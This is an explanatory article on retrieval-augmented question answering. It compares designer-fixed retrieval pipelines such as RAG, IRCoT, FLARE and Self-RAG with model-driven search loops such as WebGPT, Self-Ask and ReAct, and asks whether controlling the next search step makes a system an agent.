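# Fixed retrieval pipelines and adaptive search loops in question answering, and whether control over the next step marks agency

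## Answering questions with retrieved documents

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to produce more text. It can answer many factual questions from its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. It can also answer from documents. Software searches a collection such as Wikipedia, a company's files or the open web, then gives the model the passages it finds along with the question, and the model writes its answer. This is usually called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, a term that Lewis and colleagues introduced in 2020.

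There are two broad ways to build such a system. In a fixed pipeline, the designer writes the whole procedure beforehand. For example, the system might search once with the user's question, keep the best eight passages, and then answer. Alternatively, the designer can give the model a search function and let it decide how to search. The model picks a query, reads the results, uses them to pick the next query, and answers when it has enough information. Researchers usually call a model that works this way a search agent, though how much the word "agent" implies here is an open question.

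### Why outside documents help

A model's knowledge is fixed once training ends. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field, lists a particular client's files, a product catalogue and yesterday's news as examples of what the model would lack. A developer could train the model further on the missing material (fine-tuning), but that requires access to the model's parameters, which the makers of closed models do not provide. Fine-tuning also becomes more expensive as the amount of material grows, and it makes the model worse at things it could already do. Without fine-tuning, a model that lacks a fact may invent an answer instead of indicating the gap, and even when it is right, it cannot point to a passage that a reader could check.

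With retrieval, the document collection can change without the model being retrained, and a reader can open the passage behind an answer. In the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) say retrieval is most useful for questions that depend on names, numbers or definitions, fast-changing subjects such as prices, answers that need citations, and organisations that accept only an approved source, such as an internal wiki.

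A model can rarely take in an entire document collection. Even when it can, models use long inputs less well than short ones and tend to overlook information in the middle. The system therefore has to choose which passages to give the model.

### Queries and retrievers

The retriever chooses the passages. It takes a query, which is a piece of search text, and returns the best matches from the collection.

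Older retrievers compare words. They count how often the query's words occur in each passage and give rare words more weight. The classic weight for a word t is

IDF(t) = log(N / n)

where N is the number of documents in the collection and n is the number that contain t. In a collection of a million documents, a word that occurs in half of them gets a weight of log 2, about 0.7. A word that occurs in only a hundred gets log 10,000, about 9.2. A surname like "Utzon" therefore counts for far more than "school".

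Newer retrievers, which the field calls dense, use a neural network to turn the query and each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers. They rank passages by the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

sim(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

A dense retriever gives texts with similar meanings vectors that point in similar directions, so it can match "trained at" with "graduated from". A word-matching retriever misses that match, but it is often safer for proper names and identifiers. Many systems run both and merge the rankings, which Tang and colleagues call a robust default.

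A retriever measures how closely a passage resembles a query. Some questions also require working out what else one needs to know first, and the retriever has no step for that.

### A question with three hops

To answer the question "In what year was the school that trained the architect of the Sydney Opera House founded?", a system must identify the architect, then the school, then the year. Each fact is needed to look up the next, and each step in the chain is called a hop.

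1. From building to architect: the Danish architect Jørn Utzon designed the Sydney Opera House, according to the Sydney Opera House's *Our story*.
2. From architect to school: Utzon graduated from the Royal Academy of Fine Arts in Copenhagen in 1942, according to the biography on the website of the Pritzker Prize, an architecture award that he won in 2003.
3. From school to year: the academy's official founding date is 31 March 1754, according to the Royal Danish Academy of Fine Arts' *An Art Academy is Born*.

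The answer is 1754, though the academy itself acknowledges that the date is slightly complicated. King Frederik V had already founded an art academy in Copenhagen six years earlier, and the new one held its inauguration the day before its official founding. The Royal Danish Academy's *The history of the School of Architecture* also gives 1754, with forerunners in 1738 and 1748. A careful answer would give 1754 and perhaps mention the earlier academy.

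The search can also go wrong at either step. A search for the building's architect may bring up Peter Hall, who took over as design architect to complete it. Hall studied at the University of Sydney, according to the Sydney Opera House's *Peter Hall and the completion of the Opera House*, so a system that follows Hall would give the founding date of the wrong institution. A search for the school may lead to the present-day Royal Danish Academy, whose history page opens with a merger in 2011 and gives 1754 only further down, in a list of dates. A system that stops at the first plausible line would answer 2011 and could cite a genuine source for it.

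The academy's account of its founding mentions neither Sydney nor Utzon. A retriever given the user's exact question is unlikely to rank that page highly, because the most distinctive words in the question are the name of the building. The Pritzker biography, however, names the building, Utzon and the school on one page. If the first search returns it, two hops are done at once. The number of searches needed therefore depends on which documents turn up, which the designer cannot know beforehand.

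### Whether to search at all

Whether to search is itself a decision, because a current model may well be able to answer from memory. The building and its architect are famous, and the date has been in print for a long time. If the model can already answer, a search would take time and money and could bring in distracting material about Peter Hall and the 2011 merger.

The question is harder than it sounds, partly because a model can know each fact and still fail to combine them. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) recounts that Press and colleagues named this the "compositionality gap" in 2023, when they found that models failed on two-hop questions even though they could answer each single-hop question correctly. Later studies of the networks' internals found cases where a model had recalled the connecting item (here, Utzon) but its later layers did not use it. Looking up the first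 fact, or at least writing it down, makes the connecting item explicit.

According to *Web search tool*, a page of Anthropic's documentation for its Claude models, Claude searches when a request depends on information that is current, changing or outside its training data, and answers directly when the request draws on established facts. Under this rule of thumb, the opera house question needs no search unless the user wants a source.

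Models misjudge when to search, and the mistakes can affect their answers as well as the cost. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, gave nine models 1,188 questions, about half of them unanswerable. One unanswerable question was "What is the capital of Georgia?", which could refer to the country or the US state. With search available, the models' average accuracy on the answerable questions rose from 55.5% to 68.8%, but the share of unanswerable questions on which they rightly withheld a definite answer fell from 54.7% to 47.7%. The models tested, such as GPT-4o-mini and o4-mini, are well behind today's, so the size of the effect may not carry over. The mechanism is still plausible, because search results can make an unanswerable question look answerable.

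### Tool calls, the harness and control flow

A language model produces text and needs a tool call to run a search. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes the process. The developer first specifies which tools exist and what inputs each accepts. To use a tool, the model outputs a structured request with the tool's name and inputs. Ordinary code runs the operation and adds the result to the conversation, and the model continues from there. In an example in Anthropic's documentation, a user asks when the mathematician Claude Shannon was born, and the model calls a search tool with the query "claude shannon birth date". The search returns a web page's address, title and content, and the model then writes an answer with a citation.

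The harness is the ordinary code around the model. Van Duijn and colleagues write that an agentic language model equals a language model plus a harness, and they compare this code to the harness that directs a horse's strength. The harness assembles the model's input, runs the tools and keeps track of what has happened so far. It usually also runs a loop, in which it carries out any tool request in the model's reply and then calls the model again. The loop normally ends when a reply contains no tool request.

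The harness also enforces limits. Developers using Anthropic's search tool can cap the number of searches, and any search beyond the cap returns an error instead of results. Anthropic says it typically takes one to three searches to find a single fact and ten or more for research that compares several things.

Control flow is the order in which a system's steps run, including whether a step runs at all. Fixed pipelines and search agents differ in what determines this order. Ordinary code executes the search in both designs. In a fixed pipeline, the code also determines when to search and which query to use, whereas in a search agent, the model's requests determine both.

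### Five decisions

Every system that answers from documents settles five things, even if its designer never thought about some of them.

| Decision | If the designer makes it in advance | If the model makes it during the run |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Whether to search | Search on every question | Search only when its own knowledge seems insufficient |
| 2. Where to search | One collection, always the same | Choose between the web, an archive and a database |
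| 3. With what query | The user's question, word for word | Write one, such as "Jørn Utzon education" |
| 4. What to do after reading the results | Go straight on to the answer | Look up the academy, reword the query, or open a page |
| 5. When to stop | After a set number of searches | When the founding year seems certain |

A designer can let the model make any one of these decisions and keep control of the rest. OpenAI currently offers both options for the first decision, whether to search. The model always searches the web before answering in the Chat Completions interface, but it can choose whether to search in the newer Responses interface. OpenAI recommends Chat Completions for search only to developers who already depend on it.

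Developers can also limit a decision without making it themselves. OpenAI lets them restrict searches to a list of up to 100 web domains, while the model still writes the query. A cap on searches similarly limits the model's choice of when to stop, and a study by Xie and colleagues gives a reason to set one. They let o4-mini make zero to 19 searches per question. Accuracy on answerable questions peaked at around seven searches and then levelled off, while the model got steadily worse at declining to answer unanswerable ones.

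Search results can influence a model's next query even when the model doesn't control what happens next. Suppose the designer's code runs a search, has the model write a new query based on the results, searches again, and stops after exactly three rounds. Earlier results influence later queries, so this system has feedback, but the code fixes the number of rounds, so the model doesn't control the next step. This is a designer-scheduled loop. On the opera house question, it could find Utzon, then the academy, then 1754. But it would run all three rounds even if the first turned up the Pritzker biography and left only one fact to find, and it would stop after three even if a mistaken query had used up one of them. Tang and colleagues do not count such a loop as agentic, since repeated retrieval can come from a fixed procedure.

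### From answering tool to agent

Industry usage treats a model that makes these decisions as an agent rather than an answering tool. An earlier version of OpenAI's documentation, for example, used "agentic search" for a model that manages the search process itself, in contrast to a quick lookup with "no internal planning". Researchers' definitions vary more. Tang and colleagues judge agency by who decides the control flow, whereas van Duijn and colleagues define agents as things that act, observe the effects and adapt to the feedback. Other definitions come from outside the study of retrieval.

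People care whether a search loop makes a system an agent because an agent's behaviour is harder to predict. A designer can list every step of a fixed pipeline before the question arrives, but a search agent's steps depend on what it reads, including pages that strangers wrote. Some proposals for safe AI also rely on systems that only answer questions. If a search loop is enough to make a system an agent, those proposals don't cover many products that seem only to answer questions.

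## Pipelines in which the designer sets the steps

The simplest fixed pipeline searches once and then answers. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) introduced a system that worked this way and gave RAG its name. The system's models are long out of date, but a basic pipeline today still runs much the same steps in the same order.

### One search, then an answer

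1. Split the documents into passages. Lewis and colleagues cut a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia into chunks of 100 words, about 21 million in all.
2. Turn each passage into a vector. A neural network called an encoder does this once, before any question arrives, and the software stores the vectors in an index.
3. Turn the question into a vector with a second encoder.
4. Score the passages by inner product: multiply the two vectors number by number and add up the results. This is the top half of the cosine formula, without the division by the vectors' lengths.
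5. Keep the k passages with the highest scores. Lewis and colleagues used five or ten during training. An approximate search finds them without comparing the question with all 21 million.
6. Rerank the shortlist, if the designer has added a reranker. The encoders never see the question and a passage together, which makes them fast but imprecise. A reranker compares the two directly and puts the shortlist in a better order. Lewis and colleagues got good results without one.
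7. Generate the answer. The language model receives the question with the passages and writes.

Cutting the text every 100 words in step 1, regardless of meaning, could separate the academy's name from the sentence that gives its founding date. Tang and colleagues describe newer methods that cut where the subject changes, or that encode the whole document before cutting it so that each passage's vector reflects the surrounding text. In all of these methods, the designer decides how to cut the documents before seeing any questions.

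### Weighting the passages

Lewis and colleagues' system did not rely on the top passage alone. It worked out how probable an answer was under each of the k passages and combined the results:

p(y | x) ≈ Σ p(z | x) · p(y | x, z)

Here x is the question, y is a possible answer and z is a passage. The sum runs over the k passages.

The factor p(z | x) is the passage's retrieval probability. To compute it, the system raises e to the power of each passage's inner product, then scales the results so that they add up to one. If it kept two passages with inner products of 5 and 4, their probabilities would be 0.73 and 0.27.

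The factor p(y | x, z) is the probability that the model generates answer y given question x and passage z. Models generate text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so this factor is the probability of the first token, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on.

Suppose the retriever keeps two passages for the opera house question. The higher-scoring one describes the building, and after reading it the model has a 0.1 chance of writing "1754". The other gives the academy's founding date and raises the chance to 0.6, but no higher, because the model still has to remember that Utzon studied there. With weights of 0.73 and 0.27, the total chance is 0.73 × 0.1 + 0.27 × 0.6, or about 0.24. Since the weights add up to one, this total is a weighted average and can't exceed the chance from the best single passage.

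A variant called RAG-Token recomputes this average for every token, so one answer can draw on several passages. When it wrote a quiz clue about Ernest Hemingway, one passage had most of the weight while it generated the title *The Sun Also Rises*, and another did while it generated *A Farewell to Arms*.

Lewis and colleagues trained the question encoder and the answering model together, using the right answers but no labels for the right passage. Training increased the weight given to passages that made the right answer more probable.

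Most current pipelines drop the explicit sum. They put all k passages into the model's input at once, which Tang and colleagues call the default, and leave the weighing to the model. This needs no training and lets the model connect facts from different passages. But the answer can still draw only on the passages that one query found and what the model learned in training.

### Where one search fails

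The opera house question names neither the architect nor the school, so a single search is unlikely to return the school's account of its founding. It may return the Pritzker biography, which names the school, but the pipeline can't then run a second search to look the school up. Raising k is unlikely to help much, because the school's page probably ranks far down and each extra passage may distract the model.

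*Interleaving Retrieval with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Knowledge-Intensive Multi-Step Questions* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2022) includes an example with only two hops: "In what country was Lost Gravity manufactured?" Lost Gravity is a roller coaster, and the Wikipedia text retrieved with the question does not include where it was made. A system has to work out that a company called Mack Rides built it and then run a second search for the company, which a single-pass pipeline cannot do.

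When retrieval fails, a model can sometimes still answer correctly from what it learned in training. On Natural Questions, a standard set of factual questions, Lewis and colleagues' system was right 11.8% of the time when no retrieved passage contained the answer. Current models retain far more from training.

### Routing, rewriting and reranking

Designers have since added modules around the single search. A router uses the question to decide whether to search, how much to fetch, or which model to use. The kind that takes the least computation has the model predict whether it can answer without searching, which models do poorly. Tang and colleagues describe a more reliable method, Rowen, which asks the model the question in several ways, including in other languages, and searches if the answers conflict.

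A rewriter changes the query. Users' questions are often short and rarely look like the documents that answer them, so a method called HyDE has the model write a hypothetical answer, which should look more like those documents, and searches with that instead. For the opera house question, the model might write that Jørn Utzon trained at the Royal Danish Academy of Fine Arts, founded in 1754. A search with that sentence has a fair chance of finding the academy's page, because the model has supplied two of the hops from memory. But if the model names the wrong architect and writes that Peter Hall trained at the University of Sydney, the retriever will find pages about that university.

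Tang and colleagues point out that routing and rewriting share a weakness, because both happen before the system has seen any evidence. A bad choice at this stage weakens the answer and leaves no sign of where things went wrong. The only way to check the choice is to run the route the system did not take.

A reranker works on evidence, but it can only reorder or discard what the search returned, so it cannot recover the academy's page if the search missed it. Corrective RAG, another method in Tang and colleagues' review, grades the retrieved passages and runs a web search if they are poor. The results therefore affect the next step, but only through a branch that the designer wrote beforehand.

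### Each reasoning sentence becomes a query

Between 2022 and 2024, researchers built several systems that search repeatedly and use earlier text to shape later queries. The simplest, IRCoT by Trivedi and colleagues, relies on chain-of-thought prompting, in which worked examples lead a model to write out its reasoning sentence by sentence before it answers.

The code first searches with the user's question. It then gives the model the question, the passages retrieved so far and the reasoning so far, and the model continues the reasoning. If the model writes several sentences, the code keeps only the first. It uses that sentence verbatim as the next query and adds the new passages to the collection, which can hold at most 15. The loop ends when a sentence contains the phrase "answer is:" or after eight steps.

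If all goes well, the opera house question would run like this:

1. The code searches with the question and finds passages about the building, one of which names its designer. The model writes: "The architect of the Sydney Opera House was Jørn Utzon."
2. The code searches with that sentence and finds Utzon's biography. The model writes: "Jørn Utzon graduated from the Royal Academy of Fine Arts in Copenhagen."
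3. The code searches with that sentence and finds the academy's account of its founding. The model writes: "The academy was founded in 1754, so the answer is: 1754."
4. The code detects the phrase and stops. It then hands all the passages to the model, which reasons through the question again from the beginning and gives the final answer. Trivedi and colleagues found that this worked better than taking the answer from the loop itself.

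A single-pass pipeline cannot make the third search, because that search's query contains the name of the school. With GPT-3, the loop found 11 to 23 percentage points more of the needed passages than a single search did, depending on the set of questions.

IRCoT can fail in several ways. If the first sentence names Peter Hall, every later search follows Hall, and no step checks the name. Trivedi and colleagues used a word-matching retriever, in which "Utzon" counts for much more than "royal" or "academy", so the third search could easily return more pages about Utzon. A person would drop his name from the query, but IRCoT has no step for rewording queries. At eight passages per search, the highest setting that Trivedi and colleagues tried, two searches can also reach the limit on collected passages before the third hop.

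IRCoT's stopping rule is less clear-cut than the rest of its design. The designer wrote the test and set the limit of eight, but a sentence from the model triggers the test, so the model in effect determines when to stop within that limit. The model has no other control over the process. It cannot decline a search, since the code runs one after every sentence that lacks the phrase.

### Choosing the number of rounds from the question

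IRCoT runs its loop even on easy questions. *Adaptive-RAG* (Jeong, Baek and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "Paris is the capital of what?", which a model can answer without searching. In the paper's tests, the full loop took about 27 seconds per question, compared with 3 seconds for a single search and a third of a second for no search.

Adaptive-RAG trains a small language model to choose one of three routes for each question: answer from memory, search once, or run IRCoT's loop. Its training labels come from trying all three routes on sample questions and recording the simplest one that gives the right answer. If all three fail, the label is one search or several, depending on which the question's dataset was designed to require.

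The classifier is often wrong. It sent 31% of the questions that needed several rounds to the single-search route and another 3% to no search at all. It recognised fewer than a third of the questions that the model could answer from memory. A question wrongly sent to the single-search route cannot move to the loop if its search finds too little. When Jeong and colleagues substituted a perfect classifier to estimate the effect of these errors, the average F1 score, which measures word overlap with the correct answer, rose from 46.9 to 56.3.

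A better classifier would not fully solve the problem, because the number of searches needed depends partly on which pages the searches return, and the classifier's only input is the question. The labels also depend on the model that produced them. Jeong and colleagues used models much weaker than current ones, so a question that needed three searches then may need none now.

### Searching when the model is unsure

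FLARE postpones the choice until the model is writing. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Active Retrieval Augmented Generation*, designed it mainly for long answers, in which the need for a fact may appear only halfway through. After an initial search with the user's question, the model drafts the next sentence without looking at any documents. The code then checks the probability that the model gave to each token of the draft. It accepts the sentence if

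p(w) ≥ θ for every token w in the draft

and otherwise it searches and has the model write the sentence again with the results. The designer sets the threshold θ. At 0 no draft triggers a search, and at 1 every draft does. A single shaky token is enough, so a sentence that is certain about everything except a year will still trigger a search.

The draft also supplies the query, so an error in the draft can misdirect the search. Jiang and colleagues imagine a model writing that Joe Biden attended the University of Pennsylvania, when he attended the University of Delaware. Searching with that sentence may bring up pages about the wrong university. FLARE therefore either deletes the low-probability words from the query or has a model turn them into a question, such as "Which university did Joe Biden attend?" The two methods worked about equally well.

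The trigger relies on a model's probabilities dropping when it lacks knowledge. They often do, but if the model drafts "The school was founded in 2011" with high probability throughout, FLARE accepts the sentence without a search, even if the date is wrong. The code also discards earlier passages at each new search to save space, so the model cannot compare an old source with a new one. Jiang and colleagues saw no significant gain on two other datasets, one of short conversational replies and one of open-ended explanations.

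They also tried a version in which the model requests searches itself by writing a search command and query partway through its text. It got 42.4% of two-hop questions exactly right, against 51.0% for the threshold version. They judged that the queries GPT-3.5 wrote under general instructions might not be reliable. That was a sensible reason in 2023 to keep the search trigger in the code, but it is weak evidence about models that developers have since trained to call tools.

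### Letting the model ask for a search

*Self-RAG* (Asai, Wu and colleagues, 2023) gave more of the decision to the model by training it to write special markers along with its text. One kind of marker indicates to the code whether a search is needed. The model uses the other three kinds to grade whether a passage is relevant, whether it supports the sentence the model has just written, and, on a scale of one to five, how useful the answer is.

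Self-RAG first used GPT-4 to produce several thousand examples of each marker and trained a smaller model to imitate GPT-4's judgements. The smaller model inserted markers into 150,000 training texts. Self-RAG then trained the answering model on those texts, so that it learned to write the markers on its own.

Before each sentence, the model predicts whether to search. If the answer is yes, the code retrieves passages, and the model writes a separate candidate sentence from each one and grades it. The code scores every candidate as follows:

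score = p(sentence) + 1.0 × relevance + 1.0 × support + 0.5 × usefulness

Here p(sentence) is the probability the model gave to the sentence, and the value of each grade is the probability it gave to the best mark, such as "fully supported". The designer chooses the three weights. The code keeps the two best candidates and moves on to the next sentence.

Self-RAG is a borderline case because the model's own prediction can start or prevent a search, but the designer can override it. The model predicts a marker for whether to search, and Asai and colleagues ran a search whenever the probability of "yes", as a share of all the marker's options, exceeded a threshold. They set the threshold at 0.2 for most tasks, so a search would run even if the share for "yes" was only 25%. For one task that required citations, they set it at 0 so that a search always ran, whatever the model predicted.

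The code, not the model, builds the query from the user's question and the preceding sentence. If every passage is irrelevant, the standard procedure has no step for trying different words. It ranks the poor candidates and continues with the best of them. The model that writes the sentences also assigns the grades, so the same factual error could affect both.

### Planning every step first

A plan-then-execute system has the model break the question into smaller ones before it searches for anything, then works through the list. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval–Reasoning Processes for Multi-hop Question Answering*, treat this as one of four basic ways to arrange searching and reasoning. For the opera house question, a plan might be:

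1. Who was the architect of the Sydney Opera House?
2. Where did [answer 1] train?
3. In what year was [answer 2] founded?

The system runs the next search only because there is another item on the list. Results fill in the blanks in later queries but do not change the steps. If the first search returns the Pritzker biography and answers the second question as well, the system still searches for the school. If the academy's page mentions an earlier academy in the same city, the plan has no step for working out which one is the right one. The mistake about Peter Hall is as damaging here as in IRCoT, because the system assumes the first answer is correct when it asks the second question.

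In this design the model has some control over the steps, but only before it has any evidence. In IRCoT, the queries depend on the evidence retrieved so far, but the code fixes when retrieval happens.

Ji and colleagues report that plan-then-execute methods gain about as much accuracy as interleaved ones like IRCoT, and can send several queries at once. That saves time when the searches are independent, as in finding out which of two universities is older, but not here, where each query needs the previous answer. If the model finishes its plan before reading any pages, text in those pages also cannot add steps, which is a useful defence against malicious text.

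Some planners revise the plan when a step fails or lacks something it depends on. How much difference this makes depends on what counts as failure. If the designer's code replans only when a search returns nothing, it will not replan when the search returns a page about the wrong architect.

### Loops for today's reasoning models

The named systems above all date from 2024 or earlier, and several are poorly suited to current models. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) explain why in *When to Retrieve During Reasoning*. Reasoning models, which developers train to think at length before answering, may generate 12,000 to 25,000 tokens for one question. At Guo and colleagues' average of 23 tokens per sentence, searching after every sentence would mean more than 500 searches. IRCoT's limit of eight steps would end the loop within about the first 200 tokens. FLARE needs token probabilities, which are not available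 from some commercial models. Self-RAG needs fine-tuning, which rules out closed models.

Researchers still build designer-scheduled loops. A new one by Guo and colleagues divides the reasoning into logical steps of about 127 tokens each. At the end of each step, it estimates uncertainty from three signals: the model's rating of its own confidence from 0 to 100, how well the document collection covers the names in the step, and, at important steps, whether three sampled alternative continuations agree. A small, separately trained network then determines whether to search, and another component forms the query. The reasoning model supplies much of the input for these decisions but makes neither of them.

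Stopping rules have changed in the same way. According to Ji and colleagues, fixed limits on the number of searches can work well when the designer tunes them on similar questions, but they work poorly on questions with a different number of hops. Several recent systems therefore train a separate component to judge whether another search is worthwhile.

### Who decides what

Reviewers in 2026 draw the boundaries differently. Tang and colleagues classify systems by control flow. They put IRCoT and FLARE among the workflows with fixed control, treat Adaptive-RAG as a router, and describe Self-RAG as an early step toward agentic retrieval.

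Ji and colleagues instead put IRCoT in the same class as ReAct, an early system in which the model writes its own search commands, because both run on prompts and hand-written rules. They classify systems by how the designer produced the controller, for example by writing rules or training a policy. This is useful to someone building a system, but it hides whether the model can choose its next search.

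In their review *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), Mishra, Niroula and colleagues (2026) separate "active" systems such as FLARE from agentic ones. They argue that FLARE writes its answer in a single pass and only fills gaps on the way. That seems right, although they also say that active systems accumulate the text they fetch, whereas FLARE discards it. Their catalogue of agentic designs is looser than their definition, which requires the model to call the retriever explicitly as a tool. The catalogue includes IRCoT, whose model never calls the retriever.

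The table shows who or what controls each of the five decisions in each system, based on its designers' description. "Designer" covers anything settled before the question arrived, including thresholds and trained classifiers. "Shared" means that the model's output and a preset rule together determine the result.

| System | Whether to search | Where to search | With what query | What to do after reading | When to stop |
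|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-pass RAG | Designer: always | Designer | Designer: the user's question | Designer: answer | Designer: after one search |
| Adaptive-RAG | Designer: classifier | Designer | Designer for one search; shared in the loop | Designer: follow the chosen route | Designer for one search; shared in the loop |
| IRCoT | Designer: always | Designer | Shared: the code searches with the model's last sentence | Designer: write a sentence, search again | Shared: the model writes "answer is:", or the code stops at eight steps |
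| FLARE | Designer: once at the start, then by threshold | Designer | Shared: the model's draft, which the code edits | Designer: rewrite the sentence | Model: when it finishes writing |
| Self-RAG (borderline) | Shared: the model predicts, the designer can set a threshold | Designer | Designer: the question plus the last sentence | Shared: the model grades, the code ranks | Model: when it finishes writing |
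| Plan-then-execute, without replanning | Model: in the plan | Designer | Model: in the plan, with blanks for earlier answers | Designer: go to the next item | Model: by the length of the plan, before any evidence |

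## Loops in which the model picks the next search

In a reason-and-act loop, the model chooses after every result whether to search again, open a page or answer. A search runs only if the model requests it, unlike in IRCoT or FLARE. The loop normally ends when the model answers.

### The loop step by step

1. The harness assembles the model's input: the designer's instructions, a description of the tools, the user's question and the history of the run so far.
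2. The model writes a thought, which is a short piece of reasoning, and then an action. The action might be a search with a particular query, a request to open a page, or a final answer.
3. If the action is an answer, the harness returns it to the user and the loop ends.
4. Otherwise, the harness runs the action and adds the thought, the action and the result to the history.
5. If the run has reached a limit, such as a maximum number of steps, the harness ends it. If not, the loop goes back to step 1.

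The code for such a loop can be very short, because it contains no rule about what the second search should be or how many searches a question needs. The same code can produce a run with no searches or a run with eighty.

### The loop as a policy

Researchers describe the model's part in the loop as a policy, a mapping from everything seen so far to the next action. Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, the paper that gave the design its usual form, write the context at step t as

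c_t = (o₁, a₁, o₂, a₂, …, o_t)

Here o₁ is the user's question, each later o is a result, and each a is an action. The policy π then picks the next action:

a_t ~ π(a | c_t)

The symbol ~ means that the software samples the action from the probabilities the model assigns, so two runs on the same question can take different paths.

Yao and colleagues count thoughts as actions too. A thought has no effect outside the model and brings back no result, but it adds text to the context, and the next action depends on that text. Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in a survey of reasoning in agents, make this explicit by splitting the policy in two. With z for the thought, it becomes

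π(z_t, a_t | c_t) = π(z_t | c_t) · π(a_t | c_t, z_t)

Suppose the first search for the opera house's architect returns a page about Peter Hall. The model has a 0.7 chance of writing that Hall only completed the building. If it writes this, it has a 0.9 chance of searching for the original architect next. If it doesn't, the chance is 0.1. Its overall chance of searching for the original architect is therefore 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1, or 0.66.

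Mishra and colleagues use a similar formula in their review, with an explicit action for stopping and a maximum number of steps. They also treat the document collection as only partly observable, since the model sees only the passages its searches return. This makes it harder to decide when to stop, because when a search finds nothing useful, the model can't tell directly whether the query was bad or the collection lacks the answer.

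### A search that misleads

On the opera house question, a run might go like this:

| Step | Thought | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first thing to find is the architect. | Search: "Sydney Opera House design architect" | A page about Peter Hall, who took over as design architect to complete the building |
| 2 | Hall took over from someone, so the original designer was a different person. | Search: "Sydney Opera House original architect education" | The Pritzker biography, which names Jørn Utzon and the Royal Academy of Fine Arts in Copenhagen |
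| 3 | This gives both the architect and the school. Only the founding year is missing. | Search: "Royal Danish Academy of Fine Arts architecture school history" | A history page that opens with a merger in 2011 |
| 4 | Utzon graduated in 1942, so 2011 can't be the founding year. | Open the page and read further | A list of dates that includes 1754 |
| 5 | The list gives 1754 as the founding year. | Answer: 1754 | |

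The second query depends on the words "took over" in the first result. IRCoT would probably have searched for Hall's education next. In step 3, the model leaves Utzon's name out of the query. It also skips the separate search for the school because it already has the school's name.

The loop does not guarantee that the model will change course after a bad result. The model could have accepted Hall at step 2 or answered 2011 at step 4, and the harness would have returned the wrong answer without flagging an error. How often models do change course is a separate empirical question.

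Yao and colleagues used worked examples in the prompt to teach the model to reword its queries. One example asks for the elevation of the area that the eastern sector of the Colorado orogeny, an episode of mountain building, extends into. The first steps identify this area as the High Plains. A search for "High Plains" then returns only a statement that the name refers to one of two distinct regions. The next search is for "High Plains (United States)", which returns the elevation, 1,800 to 7,000 feet. People wrote this example to show the model what to copy, so it is not evidence that the model could do the same.

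### From WebGPT to ReAct

The design took shape in 2021 and 2022. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3 to operate a text-only web browser. At each step, the software gave the model a written summary of the current state, including the question and the visible part of the page. The model replied with one command to search Bing, follow a link, find text on the page, scroll, go back, quote a passage, or finish. The next step began with an empty context and a new summary, so the model's only record of earlier steps was what the summary contained.

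Browsing ended when the model issued the command to finish, reached the maximum number of actions (100 in the tests), or reached the maximum total length of quotations. The model then wrote its answer from the question and the quotations.

Nakano and colleagues taught GPT-3 the browser's commands by training it to imitate about 6,000 human demonstrations. They also trained a second model to score answers, using about 21,500 human judgements of which of two answers was better. Human judges preferred the best system's answers to the demonstrators' answers 56% of the time. They preferred them to the top-voted answers on the Reddit forum that supplied most of the questions 69% of the time. However, the best system made 64 attempts at each question and kept the one with the highest score, so these figures overstate what a single run of the loop could do.

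Self-Ask, which Press and colleagues introduced in 2022, needs no training. A prompt leads the model to write a follow-up question, a search engine answers it, and the model writes another, until it can give the final answer. For the opera house, the first follow-up would be "Who was the architect of the Sydney Opera House?" The model determines the number and content of the questions, but it can get information only by writing another one.

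Press and colleagues found that the compositionality gap did not shrink as GPT-3 models got larger, and this work led to Self-Ask. According to *Multi-Step Reasoning with Large Language Models, a Survey* (2024), Self-Ask beat ordinary chain-of-thought prompting by a few percentage points on three sets of multi-hop questions.

ReAct combined written reasoning with a choice of actions. WebGPT's model issued commands without first writing out its reasoning, and Self-Ask's model could only ask questions. ReAct's model wrote a thought before each action and had three actions to choose from:

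- **search** took the name of a Wikipedia page and returned its first five sentences, or five similar names if there was no such page.
- **lookup** returned the next sentence on the page that contained a given string, like the "find" function in a browser.
- **finish** ended the run with an answer.

Yao and colleagues used Google's PaLM-540B for these tests without training it further. It learned the format from a few worked examples in its prompt.

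### What ReAct scored

Yao and colleagues tested ReAct on HotpotQA and FEVER. HotpotQA questions require facts from at least two Wikipedia passages, and the score is the percentage of answers that exactly match the reference answer. FEVER contains claims that Wikipedia may support, refute or leave undecided, and the score is the percentage of claims labelled correctly.

| Method, all with PaLM-540B | HotpotQA | FEVER |
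|---|---|---|
| Direct answer, with no reasoning or search | 28.7 | 57.1 |
| Chain of thought, with no search | 29.4 | 56.3 |
| Majority vote over 21 chains of thought | 33.4 | 60.4 |
| Search without written thoughts | 25.7 | 58.9 |
| ReAct | 27.4 | 60.9 |
| ReAct, then the vote if ReAct doesn't finish | 35.1 | 62.0 |
| The vote, then ReAct if there is no clear majority | 34.2 | 64.6 |

On HotpotQA, ReAct alone did worse than plain chain-of-thought reasoning and slightly worse than answering directly from memory, but it beat both on FEVER. Yao and colleagues suggest that accurate, current evidence matters more on FEVER because a true claim and a false one may differ by a small detail.

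In the paper that established the reason-and-act loop, the best scores on both sets came from systems that combined search with the model's own knowledge. The designers set the rules for switching between methods in advance, although Yao and colleagues describe this as letting the model decide when to switch. The code switched from ReAct to the vote if ReAct had no answer after seven steps on HotpotQA or five on FEVER. It switched from the vote to ReAct if the most common answer won fewer than half of the votes.

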